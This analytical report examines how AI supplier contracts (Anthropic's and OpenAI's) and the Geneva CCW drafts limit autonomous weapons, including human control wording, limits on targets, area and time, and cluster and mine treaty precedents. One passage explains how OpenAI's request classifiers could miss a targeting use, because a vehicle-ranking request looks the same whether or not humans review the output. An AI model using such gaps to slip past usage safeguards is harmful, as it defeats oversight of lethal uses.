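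A purely static reference also misses later improvements in the department's policy. If Congress enacted the Senate committee's requirement of "ultimate human responsibility", the department would have to obey it, and the contract's permission for "lawful" purposes would narrow. But if the department adopted a stricter policy, a use that broke it might still be lawful and wouldn't breach a clause tied to the old policy. A drafter who wants a minimum standard should therefore require compliance with the rules in force at signing and with any later rule that is stricter.

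The White House ordered an update to the directive, but the department has not yet published it, so OpenAI's clause still refers to the same version of the directive under either reading.

### What a free-standing ban would have covered

Anthropic's restriction did not depend on any other text, so the contract would still have prohibited lethal autonomous warfare if the Pentagon had deleted every mention of human judgement from its directive. This is the main advantage of a free-standing ban, and it would have mattered most after such a change, when OpenAI's clause is weakest.

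The ban's boundaries were less clear. In his February statement, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that automate the choice and attack of targets and "take humans out of the loop entirely". In the drone swarm attack near Bakhmut, people chose the area and AI found the soldiers in it. Most readers would call the swarm fully autonomous, but a lawyer could answer that it did not take humans out of the loop "entirely", because people chose the search area. Amodei also supported "partially autonomous weapons, like those used today in Ukraine", but did not explain whether a swarm like that one counts as partially or fully autonomous.

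The restriction would probably not have covered a Phalanx gun with a crew ready to stop it, since the crew is on the loop. It would not have covered decision-support software either, even if a person approved its targets after a few seconds. In June 2026 Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic didn't know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such a use would not have crossed the company's red lines. The restriction therefore banned a small class of weapons but did not cover the target-ranking systems that armies already use in large numbers.

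| | Anthropic's restriction | OpenAI's weapons clause |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limit | The restriction's own words | Law, regulation and department policy |
| Effect if the Pentagon relaxes its policy | None | The limit shrinks, if the reference is dynamic |
| Words most open to dispute | "autonomous", and "entirely" in Amodei's gloss | "independently" and "requires human control" |
| First interpreter | The department, as user | The department, as user and as author of the policy |
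| What the supplier can observe | Nothing directly | Requests that pass through its own safety systems |

Both suppliers would depend on the department to apply the contract's wording day to day. If Anthropic learned of a reading it disagreed with, it could dispute it, and a court might eventually rule on it. OpenAI could do the same, but would have more trouble showing that the department had misread a limit taken from the department's own policy.

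### What a supplier can do about a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violates it. Termination would keep the company from taking part in further breaches, but it would come after the attack, too late to help the people in the truck. Those people can't enforce the contract either, because they aren't parties to it. When the federal government breaks a contract, courts generally award money rather than order it to perform, but a supplier whose model selects the wrong truck may suffer no financial loss that a court can measure.

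Leaving is also hard, because a supplier with the right to end its contract might still have to keep its model running while the department finds a replacement. When Trump gave agencies six months to phase out Claude, he threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help during that period. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 then barred companies from disabling models that the military has deployed.

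A supplier can't use any remedy until it finds out about the breach. Anthropic couldn't view the department's prompts. A monitoring tool in the military version of Claude gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the tool couldn't block anything. Once the department or a contractor had a model, Anthropic couldn't alter it or shut it down. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

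A supplier that cannot see classified operations has little choice but to ask how its software is used, but the department treated such a question as evidence against Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the D.C. Circuit identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would cause its software to stop working, although Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

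### OpenAI's case for technical safeguards

OpenAI argues that written limits are not enough and criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies. Anthropic's experience supports this criticism. A supplier that runs the model itself can refuse a request before an attack takes place, even if the customer's lawyers have found a reading of the contract that allows it.

OpenAI describes several such safeguards. It provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone. It keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", which includes classifiers (programs that screen the model's use for forbidden purposes). OpenAI staff with security clearances work with the government, and cleared safety researchers help improve the systems. The company presents these safeguards as part of the agreement, but the contract language it quotes doesn't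 include them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how firmly they bind the department, or whether OpenAI may refuse a lawful request that its classifiers flag.

Cloud-only deployment is probably the most useful of these measures, because a loitering munition that must keep searching for targets after an enemy jams its radio can't depend on a model in a distant data centre. But it doesn't rule out every fully autonomous weapon, although OpenAI argues that powering such weapons "would require edge deployment". A slow drone with a working link could send video to a model in the cloud, which would choose a truck and send back the order to attack. The delay might rule this out for missile defence, but it would hardly matter for an attack on a truck on a long road.

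Classifiers have a different weakness, because they process only the request and the reply, while any human control happens elsewhere. Suppose the department asks the model to rank forty vehicles by how likely they are to carry soldiers. The request looks the same whether an analyst will spend an hour checking the answer or a program will pass the top ten straight to a swarm. Cleared engineers may know more about how the department has connected the model to other systems, but OpenAI's phrase "in the loop" describes their work with the model and doesn't mean that they approve attacks.

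The D.C. Circuit's reasoning may make these safeguards harder to use. The court feared that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing functions the department considered authorised, and it treated the company's motives as irrelevant. A technical safeguard resembles that risk more closely the more effective it is. OpenAI can change its classifiers at any time, which gives it a more direct way to block a function than Anthropic had with a model the department already held. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says the department accepted its arrangement. But if OpenAI later blocked a use that the department considered lawful, officials could describe the block in much the same words that the court accepted in Anthropic's case.

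### Who should set the limit

The government argues that the president and Congress should decide how the country fights because voters elected them, and nobody elected the board of an AI company. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, who wrote in April that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that if a supplier of essential software reserves control over lawful uses, commanders can't be certain what the software will do for them during an operation. A department with ten suppliers might also face ten different bans, each with its own definition of an autonomous weapon.

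The strongest evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said Anthropic's leadership expected the department to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the red lines, which he described as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Anthropic replied in March that its exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas". Still, if Michael's account is right, the offer of an exception made the problem worse, because a commander can plan around a fixed ban but not around one that the supplier might interpret and lift by telephone during a battle.

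The democratic argument is weaker as a defence of the specific wording "all lawful purposes". Many of America's limits on autonomous weapons are policies that the department wrote for itself, and Congress has so far mostly asked for reports. Under a contract that defers to "Department policy", officials therefore set the limits more than legislators do.

Anthropic can defend its refusal without claiming that a company may overrule the president. Suppliers routinely decline to sell products for uses they consider unsafe, and the buyer can use another supplier. Amodei offered to help the department switch. Anthropic also knew more than the department about how Claude fails. Judge Lin, who ruled against the punishment, agreed that the department may choose any AI supplier. On this view, both sides were free to stop doing business with each other, and the government was wrong only to try to stop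 other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's models aren't dependable enough to power them. A ban justified that way should end when the models become dependable enough, and under Anthropic's terms the company would have decided when that had happened. The parties could instead have written a test into the contract, for example by banning Claude from selecting targets until the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified that it met an agreed error rate in realistic trials. That office belongs to the department, so Anthropic would have needed access to the results. The two sides could then have argued about the error rate before signing, and neither could have changed it alone.

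## The Geneva text on human control

The Geneva text needed the agreement of all 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group, had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to find wording on human control that none of them would block.

UNODA (2026), a page from the UN's disarmament office, lists the drafts. The Chair issued versions of his "rolling text" on 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026. He circulated draft reports on 7 July and 3 September, and the group adopted its final report on 4 September. He told delegates that the July draft repeated the substance of the June text, according to the UN's machine transcript of the session. In August he circulated suggestions for rewording the July draft, and delegates spent much of the final week arguing about them.

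### Banning some weapons and regulating the rest

A group of states said in a working paper to the convention's annual meeting that the rolling text follows a "two-tier" approach (CCW, 2025). The first tier bans some autonomous weapons outright, and the second restricts how states design and use the rest.

In the December draft, both tiers are in Box III. Paragraph 1 bans the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with IHL. Paragraph 2 bans any use whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and paragraph 3 bans attacks on civilians. All three bans are already law. Human control belongs to the second tier, where paragraph 6 states that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapon's use and effects are lawful, and paragraph 7 lists measures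 for achieving this.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that paragraphs 6 and 7 create a duty but don't ban weapons that inherently lack human control. The organisation cared less about whether the ban used the word "meaningful" or "context-appropriate". According to Digital Watch, an earlier rolling text from November 2024 had included a ban on systems that operate without context-appropriate control.

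Suppose an army buys a munition that finds and attacks trucks, and nobody can set its search area, limit its flight time or call it off. The ban that Human Rights Watch wanted would make the weapon unlawful however the army used it. Under the December draft, the army would lack controls it needs, but a critic would still have to show that a particular use was unlawful.

Read strictly, paragraph 6 already bans uncontrolled use, because if control is needed for compliance with IHL, an attack without control doesn't comply. But "needed" can also be read more loosely, to mean that control helps an attack comply, though an attack without it may still do so. Several governments read the provision in roughly this way. According to the United Nations transcript for 1 September, Czechia called control and judgement "mechanisms" that contribute to compliance, and said the decisive question was whether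 a system could be used lawfully in the circumstances. The United States said that control and judgement "are not and should not be legal rules or standards". A government that takes this view could concede that nobody controlled a munition and still defend the attack as lawful.

Governments that oppose new prohibitions reply that existing law already forbids the dangerous uses. If the uncontrolled munition searches a town, its user can't limit the effects, so the attack is already unlawful. In an empty desert where the only trucks are military, the user may be able to foresee the effects well enough, and then the lack of control harms no civilian. Russia told the committee preparing the November conference that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It added that autonomous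 weapons could have advantages under humanitarian law.

The reply works well for clear cases such as the town. In cases between the town and the desert, the answer depends on what the commander could foresee, and the army that launched the weapon is usually the first to judge that. An inspector could examine a munition to establish whether it has an abort function or a time limit, without having to work out what anyone was thinking. Ireland also argued on 1 September that the CCW exists because general principles need elaboration as new weapons appear. The convention's history supports this, since in 1995 its parties banned blinding laser weapons in a separate protocol even though the law already forbade weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. A ban on uncontrollable weapons would likewise add to existing law despite overlapping with it.

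### How "human" moved away from "control"

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026), an account of the January consultations, notes that the December draft moved the concept of control from Box II to Box III. This took it out of a list of general statements about the law and placed it beside the bans. Later drafts dropped the boxes and numbered the paragraphs continuously.

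| Draft | Where control appears | Noun phrase | Force of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2025 | Box III, paragraphs 6 and 7 | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Is needed"; states "should ensure" it |
| 5 June and 7 July 2026 | Paragraph 36 | "Human judgement and control" | "Are needed" |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | Paragraphs 36 to 38 | "Control and human judgment" | "Are needed"; the Chair avoided "must" and "should" |
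| Report of 4 September 2026 | Paragraphs 35 and 36, as numbered that afternoon | "Control and human judgment" | The Chair called it a "requirement" |

The qualifier "context-appropriate" was the first wording to be removed. Sweden recalled that many states had wanted "meaningful human control" and had accepted "context-appropriate" as a compromise. The United States disliked that adjective too. The August suggestions replaced it with a paragraph of factors that determine what control involves, including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics and capabilities. The United States welcomed this as a chance to spell out what others had meant by the term.

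A list of factors is still a standard, but it gives a lawyer something more definite to discuss than "context". Its effect depends largely on which factors it includes. Austria and New Zealand wanted to add the presence of civilians, although Austria already considered this part of the operational context. Without that addition, a commander could go through the list thinking mainly about the enemy and the drone.

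The Chair's second change reversed the nouns, from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". He explained that some delegations found it ambiguous to put "human" directly before "control". The American delegation supported the new order because the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and because "automated measures of control" had been part of weapons for decades. For example, software might keep a drone inside a fixed area and destroy the drone after two hours, which is control in the ordinary sense even though no human exercises it during the flight.

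Critics of the new word order feared this interpretation. Portugal thought the phrase might permit control without a human in the loop. Egypt worried that a system could meet the requirement through technical controls alone, leaving human judgement as "an afterthought". In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch's statement to the same session, Bonnie Docherty asked the group to put "human" before both nouns.

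In den Bosch offered a second sentence to balance the reversal. Under it, human beings would exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that the use would comply with IHL. He called the two changes a package. According to another United Nations transcript, Greece accepted the new order because the text was clear that humans exercise the control.

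The United States and New Zealand objected to the proviso for opposite reasons. The United States said that existing law doesn't require a specific determination of compliance and that making one isn't always possible in practice. New Zealand feared that making the determination might count as sufficient human control. If so, a commander could satisfy the clause just by signing a statement in the morning that the day's hunt for trucks would be lawful.

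Ireland proposed that humans must keep both the judgement needed to assess the effects and the capacity "to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation of the system". It wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgement indefinitely. Germany liked most of the proposal but suggested cutting "throughout the operation of the system", because those words might imply constant oversight. The cut would have made a large difference for a munition with no radio link. A commander who studied the road and set a time limit before launch would probably satisfy the shorter version. It is less clear that this would satisfy the longer version, since the commander could not intervene after launch.

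In den Bosch presented the adopted report to the preparatory committee the following week and said it specified "how such control and human judgment is exercised", so the reversed order survived. The order matters less as long as the phrase stays next to a sentence that makes humans responsible for the control. If a future treaty copied only the phrase, a government could reasonably argue that a timer is enough to meet the requirement.

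### Should, must and shall

Treaty drafters use "shall" to create an obligation and "should" to make a recommendation. "Must" also expresses an obligation, but diplomats often use it in non-binding texts for obligations that come from another source. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making certain weapons, "should ensure" human control through the listed measures, and "must" take the whole set into account in design, development and use.

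Paragraph 6 of that draft therefore treats human judgement and control as needed, while paragraph 7 only advises states to ensure it. An army that ignored every listed measure would have gone against advice, and its critics would have to base their case on the meaning of "needed" in paragraph 6.

In August the Chair tried to avoid the dispute by leaving these verbs out. His paragraphs described what control and judgement "entails" and which measures it includes. Türkiye wanted "should entail", while Austria wanted "requires". Egypt objected that the list of measures had no verb of obligation and didn't specify who had to carry them out, so states could treat it as a set of options. It asked for "States" as the subject, with "shall" or "should ensure". Even with "should", the text would have made clear that states were the ones expected to act.

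Much of the disagreement was about the phrase "inter alia", Latin for "among other things". South Korea took it as support for its view that the measures were illustrative and that states need not apply all of them every time. But the phrase shows only that the list is incomplete, and an incomplete list can still be mandatory. A landlord who must provide, among other things, heating and running water has to provide both. Whether a state may skip a listed measure depends on the verb. The August wording had no verb that settled this, so South Korea's reading was easier to defend than it would have been under "shall ensure, inter alia".

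The American delegation asked the group to decide openly between the two kinds of list. It preferred a long list of measures that states could draw on. If the measures were always to be necessary, it wanted the text to tie them closely to the rules on attacks. It doubted that this was possible for two of them, which require human authorisation for changes to the weapon's mission and a way to deactivate the weapon. India pointed out that timely deactivation may be impossible for some designs, but an exception for those designs would have the same weakness as the words "when appropriate given system design" in Senator Kelly's bill.

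By the afternoon of 4 September, the draft used "must" in at least six paragraphs, which Türkiye listed in a statement that the United Nations transcribed. They included paragraph 34, on using the weapons lawfully, and paragraph 37, on legal reviews of new weapons. The December draft had only recommended such reviews, so the wording had become stronger, although the Chair had also adjusted the paragraph to allow for differences in national obligations. Türkiye didn't list the control paragraph, but it said its list was incomplete. Türkiye interpreted "must" as referring to duties a state already has.

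These verbs appear in a document that isn't a treaty, as France reminded the group on 3 September. Delegates argued over them anyway because negotiators tend to reuse agreed language. During the same week, the United States borrowed a phrase about good faith from the group's 2019 report, and India proposed "where necessary", from the 2023 report. The next negotiation may well start from a verb in the 2026 report.

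### Which law the clause borrows from

The control provision takes its limit from other law, so the limit depends on which law the provision names. The December draft referred to "international law, in particular IHL". On 1 September Türkiye asked for a reference to IHL alone. The United States proposed "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", based on the CCW's own preamble, because it thought the broader wording might suggest that other bodies of law gave control and judgement some legal status. Brazil and Portugal preferred the broader wording because IHL isn't the only law that applies in war.

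The group settled on language from the preamble, and the Chair described the adopted requirement as serving compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". That wording can still include human rights law that applies during a war. But the clause no longer covers police who use an armed drone at a demonstration, because no armed conflict is under way.

The law "applicable" to one state also differs from the law applicable to another. Türkiye and the United States, for example, aren't parties to Additional Protocol I. Two armies could therefore obey the same sentence in the report while meeting different legal requirements, even if they agree on what it means.

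### The paragraph on making and selling weapons

Paragraph 4 of Box III in the December draft covered more than the use of autonomous weapons. Under it, states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. They could keep a minimum quantity for training and for developing countermeasures, but had to destroy it afterwards. The provision became paragraph 34 in the July draft.

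The Chair deleted it on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. He suggested that future negotiators could return to the subject. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address the transfer of these weapons and the risk of diversion, in which weapons reach someone other than the intended buyer.

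He faced a real dilemma, because a report that advises a state not to sell a weapon could make an existing legal ban on the sale look optional. He could have used "must", as in other paragraphs, but a government that objected to "shall" might have objected to "must" too.

The deletion had a limited effect because the paragraph covered only weapons that could never be used lawfully. Even with the paragraph in place, the maker of a truck-hunting drone could have argued that its product is lawful in an empty desert and kept selling it to armies that fight in towns. But the other bans in the December draft concern use, so without this paragraph none of them applies until somebody deploys the weapon. By then, a manufacturer may have delivered thousands.

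The deletion also lowered the number of every later paragraph by one. The control paragraph, number 36 in July, became number 35 in the September draft, so "paragraph 36" in statements from the last week can mean either of two provisions.

### The deletions on the last day

On the afternoon of Friday 4 September, the Chair suspended the meeting until the evening and proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially ending on time. Countries agreed on the text on Saturday, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), though the report is officially dated the 4th.

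The Washington Post attributed two last-day deletions to the United States and Russia, one concerning the predictability and reliability of the weapons and the other concerning human review of targets. Austria complained to the preparatory committee about "important paragraphs deleted" and fundamental changes that "a few delegations", which it didn't name, had brought at the last minute.

The successive drafts support the first report fairly well. An early rolling text called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using them. The December draft dropped those words, which Human Rights Watch regretted, and called only for users to be able to anticipate and control the effects. According to the ICRC, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft restored all four qualities. Another United Nations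 transcript shows that the Chair later removed "adequate" as ambiguous and extended the predictability requirement to the weapon's effects as well as its operation.

On 3 September the Chair said that he had kept the disputed terms and added clarification. In a later session, according to the UN transcript, one delegation was still asking the group to preserve the provisions on reliability, predictability and traceability. But when the Chair summarised the adopted report the following week, he mentioned only a requirement that the weapons' use and anticipated effects "can be understood". The omission fits the Post's account but doesn't prove it, because his summary was short.

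Requiring that users understand a weapon is much less demanding than requiring that they be able to rely on it. Suppose tests show that a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier once in every five encounters. Users who know this understand the drone very well, but it is still unreliable. A tester would have grounds to reject it under a reliability requirement, but printing the error rate in the manual might be enough to meet a requirement of understanding.

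The second reported deletion is harder to trace. The December draft didn't require anyone to approve individual targets. The closest provision, paragraph 7A, called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly the effects of the weapon's identification, selection and engagement functions. On 3 September the Chair split the corresponding provision in two and kept both halves, so the sub-paragraph on changes to the weapon's mission became (d) instead of (c). Türkiye still called that sub-paragraph (d) on the afternoon of the 4th. If the group had already deleted one of the halves, it would probably have become (c) again. So the deletion most likely came that night, or removed words from inside a sub-paragraph.

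If the text has dropped the human assessment, an attack must still be lawful, but the text no longer requires a person to check whether it will be. A government could then rely on software that screens proposed strikes against a list of protected sites. Czechia, which opposed treating control as a separate legal standard, had insisted that humans must make the legal assessment and that states could not hand it to another autonomous system. Support for human legal judgement therefore extended beyond the governments that wanted a treaty.

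The United States' arguments earlier that week suggest why it might have wanted both deletions. It accepted that IHL requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, using the information available at the time, but did not accept that IHL requires a formal finding of compliance. It also wanted the text to separate statements of existing law from everything else. Russia held that IHL applies fully to weapons that use AI, and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The Chair reported that some unnamed delegations did not regard predictability and its companion terms as agreed terms under IHL or as having a shared interpretation.

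That objection is accurate but incomplete. No rule of IHL expressly requires a weapon to be "explainable", but a commander can't anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably, and the draft banned uses whose effects nobody could anticipate. For that reason, the ICRC read the two provisions together as putting the existing law against indiscriminate attacks into practice. Deleting the predictability provision would leave the ban on such uses in place but remove the part an engineer could test before the weapon reached a battlefield.

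In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the report doesn't reflect all the progress the group had made, but calls it a sufficient foundation for negotiations even with the changes. Egypt took a stricter position during the talks, saying it would rather acknowledge that more work was needed than adopt language "emptied of the substance".

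### The November mandate

The expert group recommended that the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, consider and endorse the group's text and decide by consensus how the work would continue. Supporters of a treaty wanted the conference to open formal negotiations. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

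The conference ended in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Its president, Julien Thöni, said that the 128 participating states had agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban but didn't get them. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks will continue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including Russia and the United States.

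States have agreed to draft an "instrument", which could mean a treaty protocol, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The mandate leaves open whether the result will be legally binding, so the headlines that announced an agreement and those that announced a dead end are both defensible. Until states decide whether the text will be binding, they can't settle its verbs, because "shall" belongs in a protocol and would be out of place in a declaration.

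The consensus rule also remains, so the governments that blocked treaty negotiations in November can block a treaty in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the outstanding issues. Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere without the states that object, as governments did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. They would probably get stronger wording on human control that way, but it wouldn't bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

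## Limits on targets, area, time and number

A drafter can avoid much of the argument about "control" and "judgement" by limiting the weapon instead of describing what the human must do. A clause might let an autonomous munition attack only tanks, inside a marked area of 20 square kilometres, for up to 30 minutes, and with only one strike.

The expert group in Geneva has listed such limits since at least 2023, when its report called for limits on target types, duration and scope, as Digital Watch notes. But its lists contain no numbers. According to a United Nations transcript of the final session, the ICRC told delegates that the text set no maximum area or time. A limit of either eight hours or 30 minutes would satisfy a duty to limit a weapon's duration, so the duty remains a standard until somebody supplies a number. The August wording also required only that users "can" limit the weapon's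 effects. The United States, which resisted many of the fixed requirements, thought this too weak because people need to limit the effects, not just be able to.

### What each limit secures

Because a commander has to judge every possible strike before launch, each limit helps by removing some of the situations to foresee.

A limit on the type of target restricts the weapon to objects whose legal status is unlikely to change between launch and strike. A limit on area confines it to ground that somebody has examined. A staff officer can probably find every clinic and school in 20 square kilometres of farmland, but not in 500. A time limit matters because that knowledge goes out of date. A road that is empty at five in the morning may be full of people going to market by seven.

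A cap on the number of strikes limits the harm from mistakes that nobody foresaw. If the software confuses a type of farm lorry with a missile launcher, a munition with one warhead can hit only one lorry, while a drone with eight bombs may hit eight before anyone notices. Norway told the expert group that requiring a new authorisation after a set number of engagements was a very practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. The Chair's August suggestions had dropped this cap. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it, but wanted it restored to give concrete guidance. Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted it back, while Denmark welcomed its removal.

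A commander who can deactivate a weapon can act on news that arrives after launch. Where deactivation isn't feasible, the ICRC would require a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or neutralise itself. A Hague convention applied this idea as early as 1907, allowing navies to lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them lost control of them.

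The ban on changing mission parameters without human authorisation protects all the other limits. If a munition's software can widen its own search area whenever it finds no tanks, a limit of 20 square kilometres has little effect. But the August wording accepted authorisation by "a human", and Belgium pointed out that this could be an employee of the manufacturer who approves whatever change the weapon proposes. Belgium asked for "a human operating the system" instead. Israel wanted to forbid only changes that would violate IHL, because lawful updates may occur within constraints people set beforehand. An inspector could check compliance with Belgium's version using a log of changes and approvals, but Israel's version would require a legal opinion on each change.

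### The two provisions the ICRC proposed

In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asked states to add two provisions so the text would do more than restate existing law. One would ban the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons "designed or used in such a manner to be triggered by" people, or with a target profile that represents people. The other would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

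A weapon that targets people has to spare civilians, the wounded and anyone surrendering. The ICRC's position paper compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises both hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. The two movements may look alike to a sensor. Even governments disagree about signals such as the white flag, which Belgium and France regard as a sign of surrender and Canada and the United States regard as an offer to negotiate. The working paper adds that police forces might adopt such weapons and that armed groups might acquire them.

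This ban depends on what triggers the weapon, so a munition that recognises tanks would remain lawful under it even though it could kill the crew. A drone that targets utility trucks would remain lawful too, unless the restriction to military objectives by nature also applied.

Under Additional Protocol I, an object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use, provided attacking it offers a definite military advantage. A tank or military radar qualifies by its nature. A hill may qualify by its location, a bridge by its purpose if enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel by its use if it houses troops.

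The ICRC illustrates the difference with a civilian bus that briefly carries troops. Suppose soldiers board the bus at 9:00, and at 9:10 a unit launches a munition whose target profile is the shape of that bus. The soldiers get off at 9:30, and the bus returns to its usual route. When the munition detects it at 9:40, the bus looks the same as it did at launch, but it is now a civilian object carrying civilians. A tank would almost certainly still be a military objective at that point.

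The words "by nature" leave some cases unclear. Armies build ambulances, which the law protects, on the same hulls as troop carriers. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to its bed might be a weapon system, which qualifies by nature, or a civilian vehicle that qualifies only by use. A treaty could list the permitted targets instead, but states would have to update the list as armies bought new equipment. "By nature" is still much better than the wording in the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, which restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". If that phrase means any military objective, it includes a bus while soldiers are aboard and adds nothing to the duty of distinction.

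States can still take up both provisions in the instrument that they agreed in November to draft.

### What armed forces object to

The ICRC argues that its proposals reflect present practice, in which armies use autonomous weapons against objects. It also argues that a ban on targeting people would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed autonomous weapons that do so. It is probably too late for that, because the drone swarm near Bakhmut has already killed soldiers whom no human had individually chosen.

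This ban would most restrict an army whose radio links are jammed. People on foot move slowly, so an operator with a working link can usually approve each shot, and a gun that guards a fixed position can be controlled by cable. But a drone searching for infantry several kilometres behind the enemy's front line may have no link. The army would then have to leave those soldiers alone or attack them another way, perhaps at greater risk to its own troops. However, if the drone attacked without a link, nobody on the attacking side would see a soldier trying to surrender.

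The restriction to military objectives by nature could favour an enemy who moves troops in vans instead of armoured vehicles. An army could still attack the vans with a weapon whose operator watches the target, but it would need enough operators and working communication links.

Several governments also objected to the limits on area and time. China called them "quite limiting" and wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets, because armies can satisfy the duty of distinction in different ways in different battles. The United States said that IHL doesn't impose time limits in the abstract. It proposed measures to neutralise or deactivate a weapon, to the extent feasible, once it "no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated", wording based on a CCW protocol about mines. Under that wording, a munition that has found no trucks after six hours could keep searching,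 because it arguably still serves its purpose.

A person may have no time to deactivate a weapon, as Singapore pointed out for air defence. Finland added that an autonomous weapon's own software might still call off an attack when it is too late for a person to do so. A limit that permitted only human intervention could therefore rule out this safeguard.

These are good reasons not to impose the same numerical limits on every weapon, and Australia said it couldn't support wording that required the measures in all circumstances. They are weaker reasons for having no numerical limits, because a treaty could set one limit for missile defence at sea and another for drones that search roads, or require each government to publish a maximum for every type of weapon it fields.

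### Fewer than ten submunitions

The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans weapons that scatter small explosive charges, called submunitions, many of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. *Cluster munitions*, a page from an online course, quotes an exclusion for any munition that meets five conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions;
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms;
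- each is designed to detect and engage a single target object;
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism;
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

The drafters wanted the Convention on Cluster Munitions to exclude sensor-fused munitions from its ban. These munitions carry a few relatively reliable submunitions with infrared sensors. Two artillery shells qualify for the exclusion, the German SMArt 155 and the French-Swedish BONUS. Each releases two submunitions that look for a vehicle as they fall and fire at it. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so the convention already permits one kind of autonomous weapon, subject to limits on its targets and its number of submunitions.

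The drafters wrote the exclusion for these shells, so governments that kept them weren't exploiting a loophole. A manufacturer would also find it hard to exploit the ten-bomblet threshold. Loading an old cluster bomb with nine bomblets instead of several hundred wouldn't make it lawful, since the bomblets are too light and can't detect a target. The numerical limit has held up largely because it is combined with four other conditions that an engineer can check by examining the weapon.

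Even so, small differences in wording can change which munitions meet a numerical limit. The treaty requires that the munition "contains" fewer than ten submunitions, while Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) requires that it be "designed to contain" fewer than ten. A dispenser with room for 20 submunitions but only nine on board would meet the treaty's numerical requirement but not Canada's.

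The result also depends on what counts as a submunition. The American CBU-105 bomb releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four warheads that search for vehicles. It therefore has either ten submunitions or 40, and fails the numerical test on either count. A version with nine canisters would have nine or 36, so it would pass that test only if the canisters were counted. It would then probably fail the "single target object" condition, because each canister can attack four vehicles.

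But the convention limits only what each munition contains. If an artillery unit fires 50 SMArt shells at one town, it releases 100 submunitions, and each shell still meets every condition.

### Mines "designed to be exploded by" a person

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but exempts vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it. During the negotiations, the International Campaign to Ban Landmines called this exemption "the major weakness in the treaty", according to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002). The campaign believed many of these mines could work as anti-personnel mines and pose similar dangers to civilians.

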